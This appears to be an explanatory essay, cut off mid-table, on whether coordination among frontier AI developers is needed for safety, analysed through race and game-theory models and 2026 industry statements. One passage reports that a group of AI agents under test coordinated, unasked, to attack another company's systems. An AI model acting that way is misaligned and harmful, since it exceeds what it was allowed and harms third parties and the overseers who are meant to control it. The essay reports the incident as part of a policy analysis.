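# Coordination as a Safety Requirement for Advanced AI: The Case For and Against

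## What does it mean to call coordination a safety requirement?

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest existing capability. By late 2026, the heads of several such companies were arguing that AI had begun to improve faster than anyone could make it safe, and that competition kept each company from slowing down enough on its own. Critics replied that a joint slowdown was unrealistic because rivals would not keep to it, or self-serving because it would benefit whoever was already ahead.

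In this debate, coordination means that rivals adjust their actions to one another, through agreement, common rules or mutual expectation, to reach a result that none could reach alone. Safety means avoiding catastrophic harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Whether safety in this sense *requires* coordination is a narrower question than whether coordination would be good, but participants in the debate tend to conflate the two.

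### Helpful, necessary, sufficient

Someone who argues for coordination may mean only that it helps by lowering the risk of catastrophe. Or they may mean that it is necessary, because the risk will stay too high unless rivals coordinate, whatever else people do. They could even mean that it is sufficient, and that the risk will be low enough once rivals coordinate. Evidence that coordination helps does not show that it is necessary.

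*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, says that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support work on the tools for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His claim that coordination is necessary is much harder to establish than the statement's claim that society may need the option.

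Let A be the highest risk of catastrophe that people would accept, r the lowest risk the world can reach while every developer and every state decides for itself, and c the lowest risk it can reach when they coordinate. Coordination helps if c is less than r. It is a requirement for building advanced AI safely if r is greater than A but c is not, because the world can then reach an acceptable level of risk only by coordinating.

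Suppose the acceptable risk, A, is 1 in 1,000. If the risk without coordination, r, is 50 in 1,000 and the risk with it, c, is 0.5 in 1,000, coordination is required, and it is enough to make the project acceptable. If r is 0.5 in 1,000 and c is 0.1 in 1,000, coordination removes four fifths of the risk but isn't required, because developers acting separately already keep the risk below A. If r is 50 in 1,000 and c is 10 in 1,000, coordination again removes four fifths of the risk, but the project is unacceptable with or without it. The sensible conclusion would then be that nobody should build the technology, though getting everybody to refrain would itself take coordination.

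On almost any figures, coordination is not sufficient for safety, because c is the lowest risk that coordinated parties can reach, and they reach it only if they also do the technical work. Companies that sign a pact can still be careless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their faults. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a range of reactions to Amodei's proposal, and at one end is the view that only stopping the technology entirely would be enough. People who hold that view deny that slowing down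 is sufficient, but a complete stop would need more coordination than Amodei's plan does.

Nobody has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with aviation in ABC News's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026): "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." Two people could agree on every fact about AI development and still disagree over whether coordination is required, because one would accept a risk that the other would not.

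The value of r depends on what "reachable" means. In this dispute, it refers to how much care developers would actually take under competition if none of them adjusted to the others, and how much risk that would leave for the world as a whole. One company's decision to stop can leave r about where it was, because its competitors may continue. If "reachable" instead covered everything a company is physically able to do, the necessity claim would be false, since every developer could stop work tomorrow. ABC News also observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, made a related point in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest course is for them to agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sacks objects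 to their seeking special treatment from regulators, but his proposal doesn't refute the necessity claim, because an agreement between two rivals is itself coordination.

Several findings would refute the claim that coordination is a safety requirement. One is that developers acting in their own interest already take as much care as the rest of the world needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company attracts staff and customers until competitors copy it. If this effect were strong enough, developers would not need to agree to anything. It would also count against the claim if the leaders could spend part of their lead on safety and remain ahead, or if carefully built AI systems could contain the damage from carelessly built ones. Amodei hopes for the last of these. But he also regards the commercial race to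 the bottom as "very real" and wants to limit the pace of development, so he evidently does not think these forces are enough. Other executives are more confident. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found some of them bristling at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. This shows that a company can slow down alone, but not that safety is possible without coordination. Six weeks is far less than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain, and the delay binds only one company.

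### Who coordinates, and how closely

Rivalry in AI occurs at three levels. Companies compete for customers, staff and investors. States, most importantly the United States and China, compete for military and economic advantage. The third level is the AI systems themselves, because developers now run large numbers of models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The levels interfere with one another. American companies might reach an understanding and then abandon it because they fear a foreign lead. Opponents of an American slowdown argue that Chinese companies would overtake American ones, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Beijing called the American proposals a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

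Coordination among AI systems themselves can reduce safety. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei compares them to a "fanatically devoted collective". Such coordination works against the people who are supposed to be in charge, and a little more rivalry among the agents might have helped. Anyone who argues that less competition is safer therefore has to specify which competitors they mean.

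Coordination varies in form as well as in who takes part. In its lighter forms, companies tell one another what has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and incident reporting, which would require participants to give up some secrecy but hardly slow them down. Common standards go further, because every developer then has to meet the same bar before training or releasing a model. So that others can check whether developers keep such promises, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's models and safety practices.

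Arrangements that affect the pace of work involve even closer coordination. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that a failed test trigger a pause. Amodei uses the word "pacing" for a steadier restraint, in which developers keep training models but limit how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. In the closest arrangement, rivals merge into a single project, leaving no separate developers to coordinate.

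Only the last of these arrangements puts all development under one body. Centralisation is one form of coordination, but plenty of coordination happens without it. Drivers coordinate by keeping to the same side of the road, and each still decides where to go. Airlines share accident reports while they compete for passengers. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI similarly proposes a starting point for shared AI safety standards and also credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Coordination can also be partly centralised, as when a regulator sets a minimum test for all developers but leaves thousands of other decisions to them.

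Evidence about one form of coordination may not apply to another. A merged project could become a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down everything because nothing can replace it. That is a reason to be wary of merging, but it has very little bearing on whether companies should exchange incident reports. Likewise, the good record of incident reporting in aviation does not support a world monopoly on AI. Some of the sharpest critics of the 2026 proposals object to a particular form of coordination. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) fully accepts that an unrestrained race for market share invites the worst outcomes, but doubts whether the industry should police it.

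### Two ways of being sentimental

A sceptic may call all this sentimental, and could have either of two complaints in mind.

One reading is that advocates want coordination for its own sake. If so, they would still want it after learning that it made catastrophe more likely. The proposals described so far don't take this view, at least as written, because they present coordination as a way to gain time or information. It is still easy to slip into this view, for example by counting a signed accord as a success without asking whether any developer changed its behaviour.

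The other complaint is that the parties' incentives will lead them to break even a sincere plan that would work if they kept to it. The investor Gene Munster took this view in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), where he likened the promised slowdown to easing off from 200 miles an hour to 195. Biologists managed to restrain their own work on new DNA techniques at the Asilomar conference of 1975, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that the example carries over to AI, because scientific rivals may hold back where commercial rivals rarely do.

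These complaints need different answers. Evidence about risk answers the charge that coordination is an end in itself, but it doesn't answer Munster, who could agree that a joint slowdown would be very safe and still object to it.

Michael Burry, another investor, charged in September 2026 that the slowdown is self-serving, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same charge in its title. The charge doesn't contradict Munster, even though it implies that the leading companies would benefit from slowing down. Every member of a cartel gains when all of them keep prices high, but each gains even more by secretly selling below the agreed price while the others stick to it. A slowdown could likewise be good for the leaders as a group, bad for everybody else, and unstable.

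### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The owners of two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. If both shops close, neither loses trade to the other and both owners get a day's rest. If only one opens, it takes the other's customers. The table gives the value of each outcome to one shop, on an arbitrary scale.

| | The other shop closes | The other shop opens |
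|---|---|---|
| This shop closes | 3 | 0 |
| This shop opens | 4 | 1 |

Opening is better whatever the other shop does, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the other closes and 1 rather than 0 if the other opens. Both owners therefore open, and each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by abandoning restraint, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to what they get. The result is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can last without being good for anyone. Here, a shop that closed by itself would drop from 1 to 0, so both stay open.

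Suppose that Sunday trade is slow and wages use up most of the takings, so that opening alone is worth 2 instead of 4, while the other payoffs stay the same. A shop that expects the other to close now prefers to close too, since closing is worth 3 and opening only 2. A shop that expects the other to open still opens. There are therefore two equilibria, both closed and both open, and which one the shops end up in depends on what each owner believes the other will do. This is called an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they doubt their partner.

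Suppose one owner thinks the other shop will close with probability p. In the assurance game, closing is worth 3p on average and opening is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so closing is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, closing is again worth 3p, but opening is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, so opening is better by 1 no matter how much the owner trusts the other to close.

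The two games therefore need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the owners have to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 for opening on a Sunday, for instance, would make closing the better choice whatever the neighbour does. In an assurance game, good information may be enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Embedded evaluators would also provide such information by letting each company see whether the others were keeping their commitments.

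Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how much advantage a small lead brings, which no one has measured. Munster explicitly called it a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei is closer to the assurance game when he writes, in a passage quoted by ABC News, that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If so, cheating on a joint limit would not gain much either. But he also warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. A small lead could then grow until nobody can close it, and a developer that kept going while others slowed down would gain enormously.

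Neither version of the table includes the people who live above the shops, who lose their quiet Sunday if the shops open. Economists call this loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision, so whoever decides has little reason to weigh it. If a company's model caused a catastrophe, nearly all of the harm would fall on the rest of the world. Even a company with no competitors would therefore be tempted to take more risk than the public would choose, and an agreement among rivals does not by itself remove that temptation.

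A slowdown has externalities too. David Bellamy told WKAR that under a freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. He works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which he estimates is about six months behind the leaders. Delay also harms patients. Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

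## Why might rivalry make a catastrophe more likely?

The two shop owners lost a day's rest to competition. AI developers could lose far more if working faster makes their systems more dangerous, because a firm that rushes to win a prize may destroy the prize and much else. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such a race, in which firms benefit from finishing first and fall behind when they spend time on safety. An example with two firms illustrates most of the mechanism.

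### Two firms and one prize

In a simple model, two firms compete to build a powerful AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth V. Each firm can work carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 5% if the firm was careful and 20% if it was fast. We assume for now that a disaster only means that nobody gets the prize.

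If both firms are careful, each wins with probability 0.5 and then avoids disaster with probability 0.95, so each expects 0.5 × 0.95V = 0.475V. If only one goes fast, it wins with probability 0.8 and then avoids disaster with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 0.8V = 0.64V, while its careful rival expects 0.2 × 0.95V = 0.19V. If both go fast, each expects 0.5 × 0.8V = 0.40V.

Going fast is therefore better for each firm whether its rival is careful (0.64V rather than 0.475V) or fast (0.40V rather than 0.19V). So both go fast, which leaves each 0.075V worse off than if both had been careful and raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both firms fully understand the danger.

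Now suppose each firm also loses D if a disaster happens, whichever firm causes it. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful and 20% if both are fast. If one is fast and the other careful, it is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 17%. Subtracting the expected loss from each payoff gives this table of one firm's payoffs.

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| This firm careful | 0.475V − 0.05D | 0.19V − 0.17D |
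| This firm fast | 0.64V − 0.17D | 0.40V − 0.20D |

A firm that goes fast against a careful rival gains 0.165V and loses 0.12D, so it is better off going fast as long as D is below 1.375V. Against a fast rival it gains 0.21V and loses only 0.03D, so it is better off going fast until D reaches 7V. Both firms therefore go fast if D is below 1.375V, whatever they expect of each other, and both are careful if D is above 7V. Between those figures the firms are in an assurance game, where "both careful" and "both fast" are each stable.

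The two thresholds are far apart because a firm's care reduces the risk much less when its rival is going fast. Going fast raises the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points if the rival is careful, but by only 3 if the rival is also fast, since the fast rival would probably have won anyway.

In the middle band, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be careful too. The probability must be above two thirds if D is 2V, but about 5% is enough if D is 6V. A bigger disaster thus makes it easier for both firms to settle on being careful, but they may still fail to do so. Suppose that D is 3V and both firms are going fast. Each then expects to lose 0.2V. If one firm alone became careful, it would expect to lose 0.32V. If it quit, it would expect to lose 0.6V, because it would still face the disaster and would have no chance of the prize. So both keep racing,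 even though each would be better off if there were no race.

People who argue about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may be disagreeing about the size of D compared with V. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, counts AI development among the situations in which defecting is always the better choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, denies this in its title and gives readers sliders to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Either view could be right in the two-firm example, depending on those two values, D and V.

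D also counts only the firm's own losses. Human extinction would kill its owners and staff too, so their D could be enormous. A disaster that killed thousands of strangers might cost the company no more than its market value, which could easily be less than the prize. Rivalry may therefore weaken precautions against ordinary catastrophes more than precautions against extinction, at least among people who believe extinction is possible.

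### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can be careful to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

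A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the technology, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill, and one can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

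Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. Its cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal, and that gives

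s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With μ at 2 and enmity (e) at 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five reduces that chance to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects would all make the race safer. Enmity also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

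The more surprising result of *Racing to the Precipice* concerns how much teams know about capabilities. The paper compares three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in the paper's formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
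|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows its own capability is tempted to take risks if it is weak. Dropping its precautions gives it the best hope of winning, and because it seldom wins, it seldom suffers the consequences. With two teams at full enmity, each sets its safety level at half its capability. The danger then comes from races in which every team is weak, because one of them still wins with a low safety level.

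When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races instead. Suppose the strongest team leads the second by Δ in capability. To overtake a leader working at safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its system would then avoid disaster with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). These two values are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 works at a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time, however capable it is.

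According to the paper's abstract, danger grows the more teams know, but its formulas give exceptions. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. With private knowledge, μ at 4 and e at 0.5, five teams are slightly safer than two (4.0% against 4.7%), because it is unlikely that all five are weak. Ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, is never more dangerous in this model than private or public knowledge, but hardly any policy could bring it about.

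The model also assumes that the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin, which makes close races especially fierce. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead vary how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous the more decisive a small lead is, and that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the danger. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners if they learn that they are close.

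This bears on the proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies. In the assurance game, a firm wants to know whether its rival is being careful, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* is about knowing how capable the rival is. An evaluator who reports that a competitor is keeping its safety commitments may ease a race, but letting slip that the company is three weeks behind may intensify it. The model is not an argument against reporting whether companies keep their safety commitments.

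### Speed and safety from one budget

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams trade safety directly for a better position in the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety as it tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, but it delays AGI's arrival and makes the firm less likely to build it first.

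Their first result is that fragmentation raises risk. If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they devote a larger part of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom once it arrives.

Extending the two-firm example to five firms shows why extra rivals have this effect. Suppose a fast firm still has four-to-one odds against each careful one. If all five are careful, each wins a fifth of the time and expects 0.19V before counting the cost of a disaster. A firm that switches to fast wins half the time and expects 0.40V, more than twice as much. With two firms, the same switch raised the payoff by only about a third. When the cost D is included, going fast is a firm's best choice whatever the others do until D reaches 2.8V, compared with 1.375V for two firms, and "all fast" remains stable until D reaches 11.8V. A firm with many rivals starts with a small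 chance of winning, so it has more to gain from speed and less to lose if a disaster spoils the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway. In smaller markets, they expect to gain. The example works similarly if D equals V. When every firm goes fast, each of n firms expects 0.8V/n − 0.2V, which is positive for three firms, zero for four and negative for five. Each of the five expects to lose 0.04V, but a firm that withdrew would expect to lose 0.2V, because the other four would continue without it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms would stay in such a race "because other firms are racing."

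In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. The extra resources lower the chance of doom when there are few competitors, because firms can put them into safety as well as capability, but raise it once the market exceeds the critical size. A limit on computing power, one of the most common proposals for slowing AI, could therefore raise the risk in a market of two or three firms and lower it in a market of ten. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

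The model also helps explain why racing companies would ask for regulation. Common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace, so a firm can support them out of self-interest without wanting a cartel. A firm may even gain by binding itself to go slower, if its promise is believable and its rivals slow down in response. In the two-firm example, this works only in the middle band. A rival whose D is below 1.375V would go fast against a firm that had bound itself, and would win four times out of five.

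The finding about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources. A new AI company usually brings new investors, so its entry tends to enlarge the industry's resources as well as divide them. Founding a company therefore differs from breaking one up, though this doesn't justify adding competitors, because extra money in a crowded market also raises risk. The result also gives only the direction of the effect, so it cannot settle whether going from three frontier developers to five would add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk or ten points.

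### When the size of the disaster drops out

In the two-firm example, the prospect of a large enough disaster makes both firms careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that rivals may instead deploy AGI at the same point no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Tan's model has two players, a leader who deploys AGI first and a follower who does not. The leader pays a fixed cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets the prize V except for a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

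leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. Both payoffs include the term (1 − π)D, which cancels, so leading is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D. A player who deployed only when the leader's payoff was positive would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range of V between these thresholds the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss to avoid coming second.

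Suppose π is 0.8, S is 0, I is 8 and D is 100. The players deploy once V passes 10, though deployment isn't worth its risks until V passes 35. At V = 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower expects −20, so leading is still the smaller loss. If D is 1,000 instead, deployment isn't worthwhile until V reaches 260, but the players still deploy at 10, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without delaying deployment.

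D cancels in Tan's model because the follower faces the same disaster with the *same probability* as the leader. Each player assumes that if it holds back, its rival will deploy anyway, and no more safely. Sharing the disaster is not enough to make D cancel. The two firms also share their disaster, but D still affects what they do because each can change the probability of disaster by its own choice.

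The size of the disaster, D, affects the player's decision again if the rival might also hold back. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if this player holds back, and suppose that nothing happens if neither deploys. With S at 0, the player then deploys when V exceeds (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π. If q is 1, the threshold is 10 for any D, as before. If q is 0.9, the threshold is 12.5 when D is 100 and 35 when D is 1,000.

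Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. If neither side strikes first, both survive, so the harm a war would do raises the threshold for a first strike. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side treats the other's acceleration as given. This describes the two models fairly, but it considerably weakens the argument that fear of disaster cannot restrain a race. The cancellation mainly describes what happens once both sides are sure that such fear won't restrain them.

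In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so delay has value for everyone. But the equation for when to deploy compares leading with following at a single moment, so it leaves out the safety that the leader and the follower would both gain by waiting another year. Tan acknowledges that the thresholds come from a static comparison and leaves the best time to deploy for later research.

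D affects the decision again if each player believes itself to be the safer one. Leading then has an extra value of D multiplied by the difference between the player's own π and its rival's, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With the earlier figures, a player who puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 gains a premium of 10. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The people most afraid of a catastrophe would then have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trusted themselves more than their rivals. Two rivals can both act on the belief that they are the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

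Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a financial penalty on the leader for unsafe deployment. To make the leader wait as long as the players' joint interest requires, the penalty would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss from ruin, and Tan admits that nobody could put up that much money. The second is to share the prize. With the figures above, guaranteeing the follower about 42% would delay deployment until V reached 60, the point at which the players' combined gain outweighs their combined risk. Guaranteeing the follower half would remove the advantage of leading.

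### Changing the assumptions

All of these models assume that going faster reduces safety and that being first is worth a great deal. The two-firm example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that a fast firm beats a careful one 55% of the time instead of 80%, and that a disaster again leaves a firm with nothing. Against a careful rival, going fast is then worth 0.55 × 0.8V = 0.44V, less than the 0.475V from staying careful. Against a fast rival, care is worth 0.45 × 0.95V, or about 0.43V, and speed is worth 0.40V. Each firm now does better by being careful whatever the other does, without any agreement or penalty. This holds as long as a fast firm's chance of beating a careful one is below about 58%. Nobody has measured that chance for AI development.

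Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which good practice attracts customers and staff. This amounts to claiming that a careful winner gets a larger prize. In the example, that prize would have to be about 35% larger to keep two careful firms from defecting, and more than twice as large to make a firm careful while its rival was going fast. A good reputation might therefore keep careful firms careful, but it would be much less likely to restore care once firms had abandoned it.

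The argument also assumes that firms agree on the risks, as they do in most of these models. Suppose one firm believes that its own system would cause a disaster 6% of the time if built fast and 5% of the time if built carefully. Against a careful rival, it would go fast unless D was above roughly 35V. If the true figure for building fast is 20%, a disaster is just as likely as if the firm had understood the danger and ignored it. Better evidence about risk could therefore slow this firm down even if its rivalry with the other firm did not change.

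The firms in the example also choose only once and cannot respond to each other's moves, whereas those in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can watch one another and stop. The behaviour of every firm here is deduced from its payoffs. Only experiments and the record of real companies can show whether people under competitive pressure act this way.

Mergers look best in the models partly because of what the models omit. If the two firms merged, they would have no rival to beat and could be careful, so the chance of disaster would fall from 20% to 5%. But the models don't account for what the merged firm might do with a prize that nobody else could contest, or for the mistakes that a competitor would have caught.

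## Can rivals hold back without an agreement?

Unlike the firms in most models of a race, real AI companies can watch one another, slow down and speed up again. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask when firms would slow down purely out of self-interest.

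### A safety threshold that rises

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its development so far, so a firm that stops keeps what it has built and can start again later. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

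Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how strongly the firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

If both firms race, they go at full speed forever, and a disaster is eventually certain. If they pace, they stay level with the safety threshold and run no risk. A firm that is ahead when pacing begins waits for the other to catch up.

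Two racing firms see their profits grow at the rate α − β, and two pacing firms at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and both firms prefer racing if the hazard is smaller than that. But if a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gives up (1 − g)α of growth by slowing from full speed to g, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It slows down only if the hazard it avoids is larger than the growth it gives up.

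These two quantities are the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. Because the hazard may rise during a race, the theorem compares them with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would leave racing firms equally well off. The table shows the result, with figures for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
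| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate r of 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth 0.4, given by 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing is worth 0.3448, given by 1/(r − α + β + 0.9). Both firms would be better off if they both paced, but mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable, as in an assurance game.

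Suppose the firms are racing and the leader, which is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead, tries to end the race by slowing to the speed of safety. Its rival, still at full speed, catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period without risk. That is worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing throughout. If the rival instead slowed down after catching up, the leader's decision to slow would be worth 0.370. So the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

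Above the upper cutoff, self-interest is enough to make the leader slow down, even if it expects nothing in return. At an effective hazard of 1.2, continuing to race is worth 0.3125 to the leader, while the same temporary slowdown is worth 0.322 even if the rival never cooperates.

The danger has to be very large before firms hold back, though. If the two firms in the example would double their profits every year by racing, and the hazard above the threshold is constant, the lower cutoff corresponds to a 29% chance of disaster each year, the hazard of 0.9 to 46%, and the upper cutoff to 50%. If racing raised profits by only 10% a year, both firms would still prefer it to pacing until the annual risk was nearly 5%. If the public would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, this mechanism would not protect it until the risk was dozens of times higher. The firms count only their own lost profits, and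 Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society.

In their earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin*, firms also stop late. In one example, two firms that always split the market evenly would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. If they instead compete for market share, they may continue until it reaches 0.8, even though each would see immediately if the other stopped.

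Faster safety research makes restraint easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1.0 to 0.8, so a constant hazard of 0.9 would then make racing unstable. A third party could therefore help end a race by speeding up safety work that both firms can use. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing can remain stable no matter how close g comes to full speed.

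Threats don't sustain pacing at low risk either. In the main theorem, firms respond only to their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms remember the past, so that each can threaten to race forever if the other ever stops pacing. The threat works only if both firms prefer pacing to racing. Firms that remember can also sometimes both do better than pacing by taking turns developing above the safety threshold. Rivals who cooperate tacitly will pursue their joint profits, which need not coincide with safety.

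### What rivals can see

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only when it is deployed. A firm can then race in secret for a time L and gain a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps after its rival responds. Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can hold at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough.

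The paper's formula shows how short. With the earlier figures and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, a firm that secretly races while its rival paces gets the following.

| Lag before the rival sees | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
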